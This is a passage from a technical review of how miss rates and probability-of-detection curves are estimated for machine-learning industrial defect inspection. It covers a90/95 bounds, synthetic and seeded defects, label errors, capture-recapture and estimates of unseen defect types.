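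Their certified rate is not a miss rate per part. An image counts as safe if the detector finds a quarter of the defect, whether or not that would be enough to reject the part. The rate also leaves out defective images that went to review. When they tested the successful run on new images, 29 of the 256 defective images it returned (11%) had evidence loss. That is 7% of all 430 defective images in the test. A factory comparing two systems has to use the same denominator for both.

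The system was good at abstaining on poor images. In the same run, it returned 87% of the mildly degraded images but only 2 of the 128 severely degraded ones. It was much worse with unfamiliar defects. Yang and Wang kept some defect types out of calibration, and the runs with a usable threshold returned between 33% and 55% of the 67 images of those types. Between 81% and 90% of the returned images had evidence loss. A reject option based on uncertainty therefore gives little protection against a kind of defect that the system wrongly treats as familiar.

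### The price in false rejects

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, look for missed defects among the parts a model has already passed. They compare heat maps of the image. One kind shows which areas support a particular answer, "defective" or "good", and another shows everything the network responds to, whatever the answer. On a missed defect, the general map tends to overlap with the map for "defective". If that overlap exceeds the overlap with the map for "good" by more than 0.2, the system treats the part as suspicious. They also tried altering each image slightly to make the model more likely to call it defective, which strengthens faint signs of a defect.

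The test set had 110 defective parts and 894 good ones. The table shows results for a standard network and a version with attention, which learns to give more weight to the most relevant parts of the image.

| Model and signal | Defects missed | Extra good parts flagged | Extra good parts flagged per defect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model alone | 19 | – | – |
| With low confidence as the signal | 17 | 13 | 6.5 |
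| With heat maps | 9 | 64 | 6.4 |
| With heat maps on altered images | 2 | 468 | 28 |
| Attention model alone | 14 | – | – |
| With heat maps | 4 | 118 | 12 |
| With heat maps on altered images | 0 | 631 | 45 |

Dong and colleagues present the heat maps as much better than confidence at finding misses. The heat maps do recover more defects, but they flag almost the same number of good parts per defect, and the comparison uses only one confidence setting. A lower reject threshold would also have caught all 110 defects, but the paper does not report how many good parts that would have flagged.

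The zero-miss result has no statistical guarantee. If the researchers had fixed everything in advance, 110 catches with no misses would give an upper bound of 2.7% on the miss rate, but they picked the best of several combinations using the same test set. The heat maps also left no misses on a second dataset, but its test set had only 16 defective parts, so the bound would be 17% even for a system fixed in advance.

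Defects are much rarer in a factory, so catching each extra one takes many more inspections. The combination with no misses passed 250 of the 894 good parts, or 28%. In the illustrative factory, it would flag about 7.2 million good parts a year. The attention model alone misses 14 of 110 defects, or about 13 of the factory's 100 defective parts. Each extra defective part caught would require more than half a million extra inspections.

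The heat-map signal is a score, so engineers could set its threshold on held-out defects and get the same guarantee as for any model. A fair comparison would give each method the same bound on the miss rate and count how many good parts each one flags. This follows Tong and colleagues, who limit the more serious error and then minimize the other. The engineers should choose the method on one set of defects and calibrate its threshold on another.

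## Probability of detection as a function of defect size

The tests and guarantees described so far count every miss equally, but a 0.5 mm crack may be harmless for the life of a part, while an 8 mm crack may be about to break it. Small defects are also harder to see, so an inspection system misses them more often. Suppose two systems each miss 5% of a factory's cracks, but the first misses only cracks too short to matter and the second misses some that could kill. Their miss rates are equal, although the first system is safer.

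A single miss rate also depends on the mix of defect sizes in the test. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (Bismut and Straub, 2021) shows that a detection rate measured in an experiment strictly holds only for the distribution of defect sizes in that experiment. A supplier can therefore halve its measured miss rate by testing the same system on larger cracks.

Engineers who inspect aircraft, bridges and power plants avoid both problems with a **probability of detection** (POD) curve. POD(a) is the share of defects of size a that the system is expected to find, so the miss rate at that size is 1 − POD(a). If a share f(a) of the defects has size a, the overall miss rate is

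Σ f(a) [1 − POD(a)], summed over all sizes.

The usual guide to measuring the curve is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), which engineers call MIL-HDBK-1823A. According to the handbook, the aim of such a study is to find the largest crack the system can miss, not the smallest it can find.

### From hits and misses to a curve

Two cracks of the same size rarely produce the same signal. The probability of detection, POD(a), is the share of cracks of size a whose signal exceeds the reject threshold, so lowering the threshold raises the whole curve. A POD curve therefore applies only to one system at one setting. The *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023), the current American procedure, likewise covers a specific set of examination parameters.

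To measure the curve, engineers run the system on specimens with defects of known size, record a hit or a miss for each, and fit a formula to the results. The usual choice is a logistic curve in the logarithm of size:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ ln a.

Here p is the POD at size a, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of detection. The larger β₁ is, the more sharply detection improves with size. A computer finds the values of β₀ and β₁ that make the observed hits and misses most probable.

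Fitting a curve of probability of detection (POD) against defect size takes fewer defects of each size than a zero-miss test. NASA's 29-of-29 demonstration, a zero-miss test, uses 29 flaws of the same nominal size to show a POD of at least 90% with 95% confidence, and the result applies only to that size. In a fitted curve, a result at 2 mm also informs the estimate at 3 mm, provided the curve's formula has the right shape.

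The Department of Defense handbook recommends at least 60 defects for hit/miss data and preferably 120, with at least three times as many defect-free sites as defects so that inspectors cannot score well by guessing. The defect sizes should cover the range where the curve rises, since defects that the system always finds or always misses add little information. A good study therefore produces many misses. In the handbook's ultrasonic example, about one defect in three was missed.

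The table shows an invented study of 120 cracks.

| Crack length | Cracks tested | Cracks found | POD from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 mm | 20 | 2 | 8% |
| 1 mm | 20 | 7 | 31% |
| 2 mm | 20 | 13 | 69% |
| 4 mm | 20 | 18 | 92% |
| 8 mm | 20 | 20 | 98% |

The system missed half the cracks, but that figure reflects only the sizes the engineers chose to test. The fitted curve is

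ln[p/(1 − p)] = −0.80 + 2.31 ln a,

with a in millimetres. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of detection by about five.

### From the curve to a90/95

The size at which the POD reaches 90% is called **a90**. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1, so

a90 = exp[(ln 9 − β₀)/β₁] = exp[(2.20 + 0.80)/2.31] ≈ 3.7 mm.

The best estimate of a90 will be too small about half the time. The safer figure is **a90/95**, the upper 95% confidence bound on a90. To find it, the Department of Defense considers every pair of β₀ and β₁ that fits the data nearly as well as the best pair. Each pair gives its own curve, and a90/95 is the defect size at which the lowest of these curves reaches 90%.

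A pair fits "nearly as well" if twice the drop in the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the observed results) is no more than 5.99, a limit that the true pair satisfies in about 95% of experiments. With this limit, a90/95 for the invented study is 6.9 mm. A bound meant for a90 alone uses a limit of 2.71 and gives 5.4 mm. Both values come from the same data, so anyone who quotes an a90/95 needs to report how they calculated it.

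The choice of formula also affects a90/95. In one Department of Defense example, using the logarithm of defect size raises it from 5.0 to 5.3 mm. The Department says people take the logarithm more from habit than from sound modelling, and it warns against trying several formulas and keeping the one that gives the smallest a90/95.

A system may still miss one in ten cracks of size a90/95, which is a lot if each miss could kill someone. In the invented study, the fitted curve does not reach 99% until about 10 mm. The longest cracks tested were 8 mm, so that estimate is an extrapolation, and a logistic curve always climbs towards 100%. Suppose the system misses 2% of cracks for reasons unrelated to size, such as glare or a software fault. It would still have about a two in three chance of finding all 20 of the 8 mm cracks. The handbook describes curves that level off below 100%, but to show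 that the ceiling is above 99%, the engineers would need to detect 299 large cracks without a miss, as in an ordinary zero-miss test.

The 90/95 target has no strong justification. Parker and colleagues searched fifty years of NASA documents without finding a rationale for it, and Bismut and Straub trace the target to a 1979 account that described it as arbitrary.

Parker and colleagues also found serious errors in Bishop's 1973 study, which tested several inspectors on 420 fatigue cracks and was the basis for NASA's first standard flaw sizes. To get large enough groups, Bishop pooled cracks of very different sizes, in one case from 0.43 to 4.5 mm deep. Bishop then took the smallest crack in such a group as the detectable size, although the deeper cracks had raised the group's detection rate. The study had no sound specimens, so an inspector who reported a crack everywhere would have scored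 perfectly. Chemical etching had also made many of the cracks visible to the naked eye. Researchers repeat the pooling error when they report one detection rate for a learned model across all defect sizes.

### Crack growth and the next inspection

If one inspection of an aircraft or bridge misses a crack, a later one may find it. Engineers calculate how long the largest crack an inspection might miss would take to break the part, and schedule several inspections within that time, as with the shorter intervals for the Pratt & Whitney blades. Since the 1970s, the US Air Force has used this reasoning to fly aircraft with growing cracks, as long as it monitors and repairs the cracks regularly.

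The crack also gets easier to find as it grows. Suppose a crack in the invented example is 2 mm long at one inspection, 4 mm at the next and 8 mm at the third. The system's probability of missing it is 31%, 8.3% and 1.8% respectively. If the three results are independent, the probability that the system misses the crack at all three inspections is about 1 in 2,200.

If misses instead depend on a permanent feature of the crack, such as its angle to the beam, a crack that is hard enough to miss at 8 mm would also have been missed at 2 mm and 4 mm. The chance of missing it three times is then 1.8%, about 40 times higher than if the misses were independent.

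Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, measured how much the chance of missing a crack depends on the crack itself. Five inspectors looked for 105 simulated cracks in X-ray images of a weld, and repeated the task about a week later. The modelled depth at which an inspector would just detect a crack had a standard deviation of 14.85 microns between cracks, 4.12 microns between inspectors, and 2.09 microns between repeat looks by the same inspector.

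Detection therefore depended far more on the crack than on the inspector or the occasion. According to these estimates, inspectors miss one in ten cracks that are 53 microns deep. Given the estimated spreads, a second inspector would also miss about 70% of those the first had missed, compared with 10% if their misses were independent.

A learned model is likely to be at least as consistent, since the same software gives the same score to the same image. New images differ a little, but if the camera, the angle and the model stay the same, so do most of the causes of a miss. Changing the angle or adding a second method therefore gives more protection than repeating the inspection more often.

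### When size does not explain the misses

A POD curve plotted against defect size is useful only if detection depends mainly on size. In the weld images, tight cracks were harder to see than open ones, and the irregular surface of the weld bead camouflaged small cracks. Changing a tight crack's orientation by a few degrees could make it disappear from the image.

In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) fitted probability of detection (POD) curves to the results of a neural network that finds cracks in photographs. They used 239 photographs in which a bridge inspector had marked the crack's length on the steel. The network did better than two published estimates of human visual inspection on cracks shorter than 150 mm, but better than only one of them on longer cracks.

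The comparison is probably biased in the network's favour. An inspector had already found and measured every crack in the test, whereas the human estimates account for cracks that people overlook. The photographer had also pointed the camera at each crack, and the network might have learned to associate inspectors' markings with nearby cracks.

The study shows why crack length in millimetres is not enough to predict the POD. The photographs were taken from 0.5 to 5 metres away, so the same crack can cover ten times as many pixels in one image as in another. The network also resizes every photograph to 1,500 pixels on its longer side, which discards two thirds of the resolution of the largest ones. Kompanets and colleagues found that the POD rose with resolution. They calculated that, with a camera whose pixels each cover about 0.4 mm of steel at 3 metres, the network would outperform conventional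 visual inspection at distances up to 3 metres.

An engineer can put such a factor into the formula. If r is the resolution in pixels per millimetre, the curve becomes

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ ln a + β₂ ln r.

The engineer can then calculate a90/95 at the worst resolution the system will accept, and make that resolution a limit of its operating domain, the range of conditions the test results cover. The same method can account for angle, surface finish or material, but each factor requires test defects that vary in that factor, and the specimens soon become too expensive.

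Detection may not rise steadily with size, and adding other factors to the model does not fix this. A network might find a 20 mm crack and miss a 200 mm one because its training images contained few cracks that long or because the crack runs off both sides of the image. A logistic curve cannot rise and then fall, so the fit would hide the decline, and a90/95 would no longer mark a size above which cracks are reliably found. The simplest safeguard is to plot the raw fraction of defects detected at each size before fitting a curve, and to test on defects larger than any the factory expects.

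### Averages that hide hard cases

The Department of Defense gives an example of four inspections of four different engine disks. Pooling the results as if they came from one inspection gave narrow confidence bounds and an a90/95 of 3.4 mm. But the average curve did not describe any of the disks, and the individual curves were so different that they hardly fell within those bounds. An analysis that allowed for these differences gave the same average curve, with an a90 of 1.5 mm, but raised a90/95 to 20 mm.

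A factory can make the same mistake by pooling results from several cameras, suppliers or alloys. If it runs one model on eight production lines, it should fit a curve for each line, or at least check whether the lines differ.

**Quantile POD** addresses the same problem when the hard cases cannot be separated in advance. An ordinary POD curve averages over all cracks of a given size. Suppose that nine in ten cracks of 4 mm each have a 99% chance of detection, and the tenth has a 27% chance. The average is 92%, as in the invented study, but the highest POD that at least 95% of these cracks reach is 27%. In 2014 Li, Meeker and Thompson proposed reporting a low quantile like this one, with a confidence bound, when safety is at stake.

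In the weld study, the estimated average POD for cracks 53 microns deep is 90%, but for the hardest 5% of combinations of crack and inspector it is below 1%. The POD for any one combination rises steeply with depth, so a small increase in depth is enough to bring most combinations up to 90%. At 61 microns, 95% of them have a POD of at least 90%. These figures use the best estimates only, and the spread between inspectors is very uncertain because there were only five.

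For a learned model, engineers have to decide what variation the quantile covers. A fixed model either flags a given image or doesn't, so each image's POD is 0 or 1. Measuring how POD varies between groups such as cameras, part types or batches of material is more useful, but it requires enough defects in each group.

### Simulated cracks

Xia and colleagues simulated their cracks because making more than 100 real ones at random places in a weld would be very expensive. **Model-assisted probability of detection (POD)** uses a physical model of the inspection to replace some of the specimens. The Department of Defense describes a case in which engineers measured how well an eddy current system found machined notches in a complicated engine part. They then used laboratory comparisons of notches and fatigue cracks to estimate the POD for cracks in that part.

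The weld study went further, generating every image from a computer model of the weld, the cracks and the X-ray equipment. Real inspectors viewed the images, and the viewing procedure affected how many cracks they found. They missed far more when each could choose how to map the image's grey levels to the screen, so the researchers fixed the mapping and ran the trial again.

The evidence for the simulator's accuracy does not fully cover the use the researchers propose. In one comparison, simulated and measured film density agreed to within about 2% over a range of aluminium thicknesses, and in another, a simulated casting flaw looked much like the radiograph of the real one. Neither comparison tested whether inspectors miss the same cracks in real images as in simulated ones. The simulated cracks were also simple, open notches, and the researchers acknowledge that cracks in ageing parts are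 more irregular.

They also suggest testing learned models on such images. That use needs a separate check, because a network can respond to differences in noise or texture that a person would ignore. Scoring a small set of real cracks alongside simulated copies of the same cracks would show whether the network responds to both in the same way.

### A commercial model on weld mock-ups

*Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) describes Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's test of a Trueflaw model for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The model searches for flaws in ultrasonic scans of welds that join different metals. The laboratory scanned mock-up welds, mostly containing thermal fatigue cracks, using the same procedure that had produced the model's training data. A senior ultrasonic inspector then compared each of the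 model's indications with the known flaws.

The April 2025 version found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 40 flaws. The laboratory gives 95% bounds of 81.5% and 99.2% on the detection rate. It also reports a 44% probability of a false call, the industry's name for a false reject. The laboratory did not count the sound regions that the model correctly ignored, so the 44% is not the share of sound welds the model would flag. The laboratory's other figures imply nearly 50 false calls alongside the 37 correct detections.

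In June the laboratory received a newer version, which found every flaw but made more false calls. A later poster by Elen, *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, reports the same pattern but dates the version to July.

If the 40 flaws were a random sample of the flaws in real welds, detecting all of them would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 7.2% on the miss rate. But the laboratory chose and manufactured these flaws in a few specimens, so they may resemble each other more than real flaws do.

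It also isn't clear that the new version is better. If two equally good versions disagreed on three flaws, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the newer one detected all three and the older one missed them. The extra false calls could also come from a lower threshold. If the vendor had learned which flaws the first version missed, the second result would be even weaker evidence of improvement. A fairer comparison would set both versions to produce the same number of false calls and test them on new flaws.

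The result also does not give a flaw size that the model can be trusted to find. The laboratory listed POD curves among its next steps, but its 40 flaws are fewer than the 60 that the Department of Defense recommends. The perfect score makes fitting a curve harder, because a logistic curve has no unique fit when every result is a hit. The laboratory would have to add smaller or more difficult flaws until the new version missed some, to find the size at which misses begin. It would also need more varied specimens, because in a separate experiment at the laboratory, a network trained on one specimen found none of the flaws in another.

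## Testing when real defects are scarce

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested the Trueflaw model on manufactured flaws, and most teams that need test defects do something similar. The example factory would take three years to collect 299 natural defects. To go faster, its engineers could use parts that earlier inspections rejected, damage good parts on purpose, insert recorded flaw signals into clean scans, or have a generative model add defects to images of good parts. Defects from all of these sources differ from those in production, often in ways that make the miss rate look too low.

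### Archived rejects

Archives of rejected parts leave out the defects that earlier inspectors missed. *Supervised Anomaly Detection for Complex Industrial Images* (Baitieva, Hurych et al., 2024) reports that people can overlook as many as 25% of the defects of some types. Suppose the inspectors who built an archive missed a quarter of all hairline cracks, and a new model misses 1% of the cracks they found and 40% of the ones they missed. The model's miss rate would be 1% on the archive but about 11% on the production line (0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 40%).

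To correct the figure, the engineers need cracks that the old inspection missed, found in customer returns, in parts that failed at a later assembly step, or by teardown. They should score the model on these cracks separately, because a handful would barely change an average over hundreds of archived rejects. The team would learn more from seeing the model miss four out of ten such cracks than from testing it on another hundred rejects.

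Engineers can also put real defective parts back on the line, a practice called **seeding**. This tests the camera, lamp, part handling, software and threshold together, whereas a stored image tests only the model and its threshold. Each seeded part needs a mark that the camera cannot see, and someone has to check that every one is recovered, since a missing one may ship.

### Parts damaged on purpose

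Most public datasets for industrial anomaly detection contain good parts that researchers scratched, dented or contaminated in a laboratory. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) point out that most recent datasets have only four or five types of defect, while a real production line can have more than 20. People who damage parts by hand also tend to leave out what the researchers call logical defects, such as a missing or wrongly bent wire.

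One study compared eight detectors that learn without real defects on several datasets. Its main measure was AUROC, the chance that a random defective part scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recent detectors score above 0.999 on MVTec AD, the most popular laboratory dataset. GLASS, one of these detectors, scored 0.79 on photographs of a small soldered component from a production line at Valeo, the car parts supplier. With the threshold set so that 2% of the defective Valeo parts passed, even the best detector rejected 72% of the good ones.

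Laboratory damage can be harder to detect than real production defects. At the same miss rate, the best detector rejected 70% of good parts on a laboratory dataset that includes missing and misplaced components, and 29% on one set of real production defects. The difficulty seems to depend on whether the test contains the kinds of defect that production makes, and on how much the good parts vary.

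In ultrasonic inspection, the usual substitute for a crack is a notch cut by electrical discharge machining. *The Effect of Different Flaw Data to Machine Learning Powered Ultrasonic Inspection* (Koskinen, Virkkunen and colleagues, 2021) compared notches and cracks in a pipe weld that joins two metals. A network trained only on a 6 mm crack kept missing a notch of the same size, although one trained only on the notch found the crack. The crack's signal had two peaks, while the notch's had one. A good result on one type of flaw is therefore weak evidence about the other, even at the same size.

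### Flaw signals inserted into real scans

Software can reuse a recorded flaw signal many times. It extracts the difference between a scan of a flawed weld and a scan of a clean stretch, and adds it to a clean scan from another location. It can also weaken the signal to imitate a smaller flaw, on the assumption that signal strength matters most for detection.

Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019), in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, used three real fatigue cracks in a steel pipe, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep, to make 20,000 scans for training and validating a network. They then generated 200 new scans, 86 of them with a crack. The network found every crack and made no false calls. Three experienced inspectors did worse on the same images, each making between 2 and 917 false calls.

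If the 86 cracks were independent, the upper confidence bound on the network's miss rate would be 3.4%. But they were all versions of the same three cracks, and detecting three out of three gives a bound of 63%. Even that bound is too favorable, because the network was trained on those same three cracks. The researchers write that three flaws are clearly too few to represent natural variation, and they do not expect the network to work on cracks in general.

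The insertion can also leave traces, and a network may learn to recognise the edge of a pasted patch instead of the crack inside it. It will then score very well on any test made with the same software. To prevent this, both teams also copied clean patches from one place to another, so that a pasted patch no longer implied a crack. All of Koskinen and colleagues' scans used one weld as background, which the network memorised, so they cropped the images to fix this. They conclude that either the test flaws must be free of such artefacts or engineers must check which features drive the model's decisions.

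### Simulated and generated defects

A simulator or a generative model can produce defect images without a flawed specimen for each one, but the defects can be unrealistic in ways that are hard to see. Koskinen and colleagues simulated notches in a simplified model of their weld and thought the inserted signals looked plausible. Networks trained on these signals made as many as 131 false calls and missed real flaws of every type, including some of the largest. The researchers suggest that a more detailed simulation might do better.

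Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, tested synthetic defects as training data for inspecting reusable plastic crates. A classifier trained only on synthetic defects, made by blending textures into images of good crates, reached an AUROC of 0.70 on real damage. Adding 10% of the available real defects to the training data raised this to 0.88. On the textured surfaces in MVTec AD, the same comparison gave 0.995 and 0.994, so a team that checked its synthetic defects only on that benchmark would have seen no benefit from adding real ones.

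The researchers also compared how synthetic and real defects change the numbers that a neural network computes from an image. An angle of 0° means both kinds of defect change the numbers in the same direction, and 90° means the changes are unrelated. The angle was 73° for the crates and 42° for the textures. The angle between two halves of the real crate defects was only 23°.

Results for ball screws, a machine part, are less discouraging. In *SynSur* (2026), a detector trained on real defects had an average precision (a score from 0 to 1) of 0.595. Training only on synthetic defects lowered the score to 0.294, whereas replacing a quarter of the real defects with synthetic ones hardly changed it. *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (2026) reports that accuracy on the same images stopped improving once about half of the training images were real.

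These experiments are about training, where a poor synthetic defect may still be useful. Testing is stricter because the model must miss synthetic defects as often as real ones. In *Towards High-Resolution Industrial Image Anomaly Detection* (2025), comparisons of methods were consistent across synthetic and real data. This gives some support for using synthetic defects to choose between models, even when they can't be used to estimate a miss rate.

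A generated test set can also have the same bias as archived rejects. *ISP-AD* (2025), a large dataset from a screen printing line, excludes synthetic defects that fell below a visibility threshold, which an expert helped tune. This removes images in which the defect has effectively vanished, but it also leaves out any synthetic defect that a person would overlook.

Sapoutzoglou and colleagues use generated defects to train the classifier in their electric-shaver system. They fitted a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to 50 real images of three print defects: fingerprints, smudges and interrupted print. They then trained classifiers on 10 to 15 real images of each type plus synthetic ones, and tested them on 24 real images. When the total rose from 50 to 500 training images per type, the better classifier classified 20 of the 24 test images correctly, up from 16.

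Sapoutzoglou and colleagues were right to test only on real defects, but 24 images are very few. Every training set included synthetic images, so the experiment does not show how well the classifier would have done if trained on real images alone. The generator also learned from 30 real images of interrupted print while the classifier trained on 15, so some of the test images may have been used to train the generator. Most importantly, the classifier only names defects, so its errors are wrong names, and the paper reports no miss rate for the whole system.

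Training and test defects should not come from the same generator, because a model can learn regularities that the generator leaves in its images and use them to detect the test defects. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review, warns that synthetic defects can create shortcuts that real defects do not share. For example, if every generated scratch has slightly blurred edges, a model that learns to detect the blur will catch all the generated scratches in the test but may miss real ones.

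Koskinen and colleagues show how much overlap between training and test flaws can matter. They had six flaws in one pipe, from 2 to 26 mm. When versions of all six were in both the training and test data, the network found everything, and a90/95 was about 1 mm. When it trained on only the two largest cracks, a90/95 was 7.65 mm. They say the 1 mm figure may be over-optimistic, and it also depends on misses of near-zero size that they added to fit the POD curve. Overlap does not explain the whole difference, because the training data in the second case also lacked small flaws.

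The safest rule is to split the data by physical defect before generating any synthetic examples. If a crack is in the test set, no copy of it can be in the training set, and the generator must not have been trained on it.

### Defects among the good parts

Human inspectors also label some defective parts as good. In *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors*, such mislabeling explains most of the "good" sensors that the system flagged. The paper's figures conflict, implying that the system flagged either 29 or 60 of the 270 sensors labeled good. The example below uses 29 and assumes that 20 of them were defective, along with ten of the "good" sensors that the system passed.

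| Labels used | Defective sensors | Missed by the system | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspectors' original labels | 96 | 6 | 6.3% |
| After rechecking only the "good" sensors that the system flagged | 116 | 6 | 5.2% |
| After rechecking every "good" sensor | 126 | 16 | 12.7% |

Rechecking only the sensors on which the inspectors and the system disagree can lower the measured miss rate but not raise it, because it can add catches but no misses. Teams naturally do this because they have no reason to recheck sensors that both passed. To get an accurate figure, the team has to recheck at least a random sample of those sensors, preferably by a different method.

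A test set can also contain good parts labelled defective. If 3 of the 299 parts in a zero-miss test are mislabelled this way, a perfect system will accept them and fail the test. The engineers may be right to re-examine the three apparent misses, but a reviewer who knows that the system accepted a part is more likely to agree with it. The engineers should confirm every defect before the test, or have somebody review catches and misses together without knowing which is which.

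Overlooked defects also affect training. In the 2025 benchmark, Baitieva and colleagues replaced some of the good training images with defective ones. At 16% contamination, the AUROC of the strongest detector fell from 0.89 to 0.85, and that of a weaker one from 0.80 to 0.69. This matters little for a factory with very few defects that picks its good parts at random, but more when the images come from a batch with more defects than usual.

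### Estimating what two inspectors both missed

**Capture-recapture** estimates how many defects nobody found. Ecologists use it to count animals by trapping some, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second trapping. For defects, two inspectors examine the same parts without seeing each other's results.

Suppose a machine finds 90 defects, a person finds 80, and 76 of these are the same. The machine caught 76 of the person's 80 defects, or 95%. If it caught the same share of all defects, then its 90 are 95% of the total, which is

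90 × 80 / 76 ≈ 95.

The machine found 90 defects and the person found 80, with 76 found by both, so together they found 90 + 80 − 76 = 94 different defects. The estimated total is about 95, which leaves about one undetected. The estimated miss rate is 5% for the machine and 16% for the person. For small counts, statisticians prefer Chapman's estimator of the total, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the two inspectors' counts and m is the number found by both. Here it also gives about 95, with a standard error of about one defect.

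That precision is misleading, because the method assumes that the inspectors miss defects independently. A faint crack is hard for both. Let the machine find a share p₁ of all N defects and the person a share p₂, and let c be the amount by which the share that both find exceeds p₁p₂. The estimate then comes out near

N × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + c),

which is below N whenever c is positive. For example, suppose there are really 120 defects, of which the machine finds 75% and the person 67%. If their misses were independent, they would have 60 finds in common. If they struggle with the same faint defects and have 76 in common, the counts are again 90, 80 and 76, and the estimate is again 95. But 26 defects are still undiscovered, and the machine's miss rate is 25%, not 5%. Nothing in the three counts can tell the engineers which case they are in.

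The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum when both inspectors look at the same kind of image. If one uses a camera and the other ultrasound, a defect that is hard for one to detect may be easy for the other, which reduces c. If c becomes negative, the estimate is too high, which is safer than an estimate that is too low.

Some factories also save effort by showing the person only the parts that the machine flagged. Every defect the person finds is then one the machine also found, so the estimated total equals the machine's own count and its estimated miss rate is zero. The person has to examine the passed parts too. If 1 in 100,000 parts is defective, finding 80 defects means examining at least eight million parts. This is realistic mainly while a factory is replacing human inspection and both the person and the machine still check every part.

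Sometimes nobody can tell whether two inspectors found the same defect, for example when a part has many identical pieces that move around. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that the defect rate can be estimated from just the two inspectors' counts for each part. Parts with more defects give both inspectors higher counts, and how strongly the counts rise together is used to estimate the share of defects each inspector finds. In a simulation with ten defects per part and inspectors who found 40% and 70% of them, the estimate after 100 parts averaged 10.5 defects per part, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The method suits parts with many small flaws rather than rare defects, and it still assumes independent inspectors. If some batches are worse than others, that also makes the counts rise together, and the estimate will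 again be too low.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture for decades to judge whether a document needs more review. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors, more than most factories would assign to one part. Researchers can check the method by seeding known defects. In experiments described in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Briand and colleagues put between 15 and 29 defects back into each of four requirements documents before professionals inspected them. These were real defects from the documents' own history, some of them discovered only in later phases of development. A factory could do the same with parts that customers return as defective.

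### Types of defect that have not appeared yet

Even a complete count of past defects leaves out types that the factory has not produced yet. The Good–Turing method estimates how often such types will appear. If 6 of 200 recorded defects are each the only example of their type, then about 6/200, or 3%, of future defects will be of a type never seen before.

If we remove one of the 200 records at random, the chance that its type does not appear among the other 199 is exactly 6 in 200. The next defect to arrive has 200 earlier records instead of 199, so the chance that its type is new is nearly the same.

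Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the estimate to software and call it a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29% and the true unseen share 28%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true share in only 53% of the runs. A 95% upper limit therefore requires adding a margin to the estimate. For the factory's 200 records, a standard normal approximation puts the limit at about 6%, if four other types have appeared exactly twice. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the unseen share is reliable for every possible distribution of types.

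The calculation also depends on repeat reports, so Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against archives that list each defect only once, no matter how many people encountered it. The result changes with how narrowly engineers define a type. Few types will appear only once if engineers file every crack under "crack", but nearly all will if they describe each crack in detail.

Defects that share a cause are also a problem here, as they are in a test set. Suppose the 200 defects came from 50 separate faults, and ten types each came from only one fault. Then about 10/50, or 20%, of future faults will produce a new type. The record also omits any type that every inspection misses, so the 3% estimate is probably too low.

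### What unseen types do to the bound

Test defects from an archive, a workshop or a generator are all of known types. If the system misses a share m of familiar types and a share u of unfamiliar ones, and 3% of future defects are unfamiliar, its overall miss rate is

0.97m + 0.03u.

| Miss rate on familiar types | Overall, if it misses all unfamiliar ones | Overall, if it misses half | Overall, if it misses 10% |
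|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Without evidence about u, the engineers must assume the worst case, and no number of familiar test defects will bring the bound below 3%. Going from 299 defects to 2,995 lowers the bound from 4.0% to 3.1%.

A fresh random sample of production defects avoids the problem because it contains new types in their natural proportion. About nine of 299 defects would be of new types, so a system that caught all 299 would have shown that it can catch some new types. This is a good reason to prefer natural defects for the final test, even if everything before it uses synthetic ones.

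### Whether anomaly detectors catch unfamiliar types

Supporters of anomaly detectors argue, reasonably, that a good test result should carry over to new types of defect, because a detector that learns only from good parts has never seen a defect of any type and so every defect in its test is unfamiliar. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (Zanon Diaz, Siogkas and Corcoran, 2025) gives some evidence for this. Its detector for the seals of sterile packaging learned from good images. The detector missed 1.7% of defective seals when its threshold was also set from good images alone, at two standard deviations above the average score, and 7.8% when the threshold was chosen for the best accuracy on labelled images.

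The low miss rate came with many false rejections. A threshold at two standard deviations should reject about 2% of good seals, but the published precision and accuracy imply that it rejected about 18%. A second scoring method caught every defect but rejected about 68% of good seals. The Valeo results have the same pattern. Some of these catches may be accidental, as in the Bosch test without its acceptance rules, so they are weak evidence that a detector recognises new types of defect.

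Designers also build knowledge of old defects into these systems. Zanon Diaz and colleagues inspect only a strip along the seal, because all the defects in their dataset occur there. Their system would miss a new type of defect elsewhere on the package, and no test on seal defects would reveal this. Thresholds can also depend on known defects, and *FLASH* (2026) criticises benchmarks for setting them with real defects that a factory would not have before deployment.

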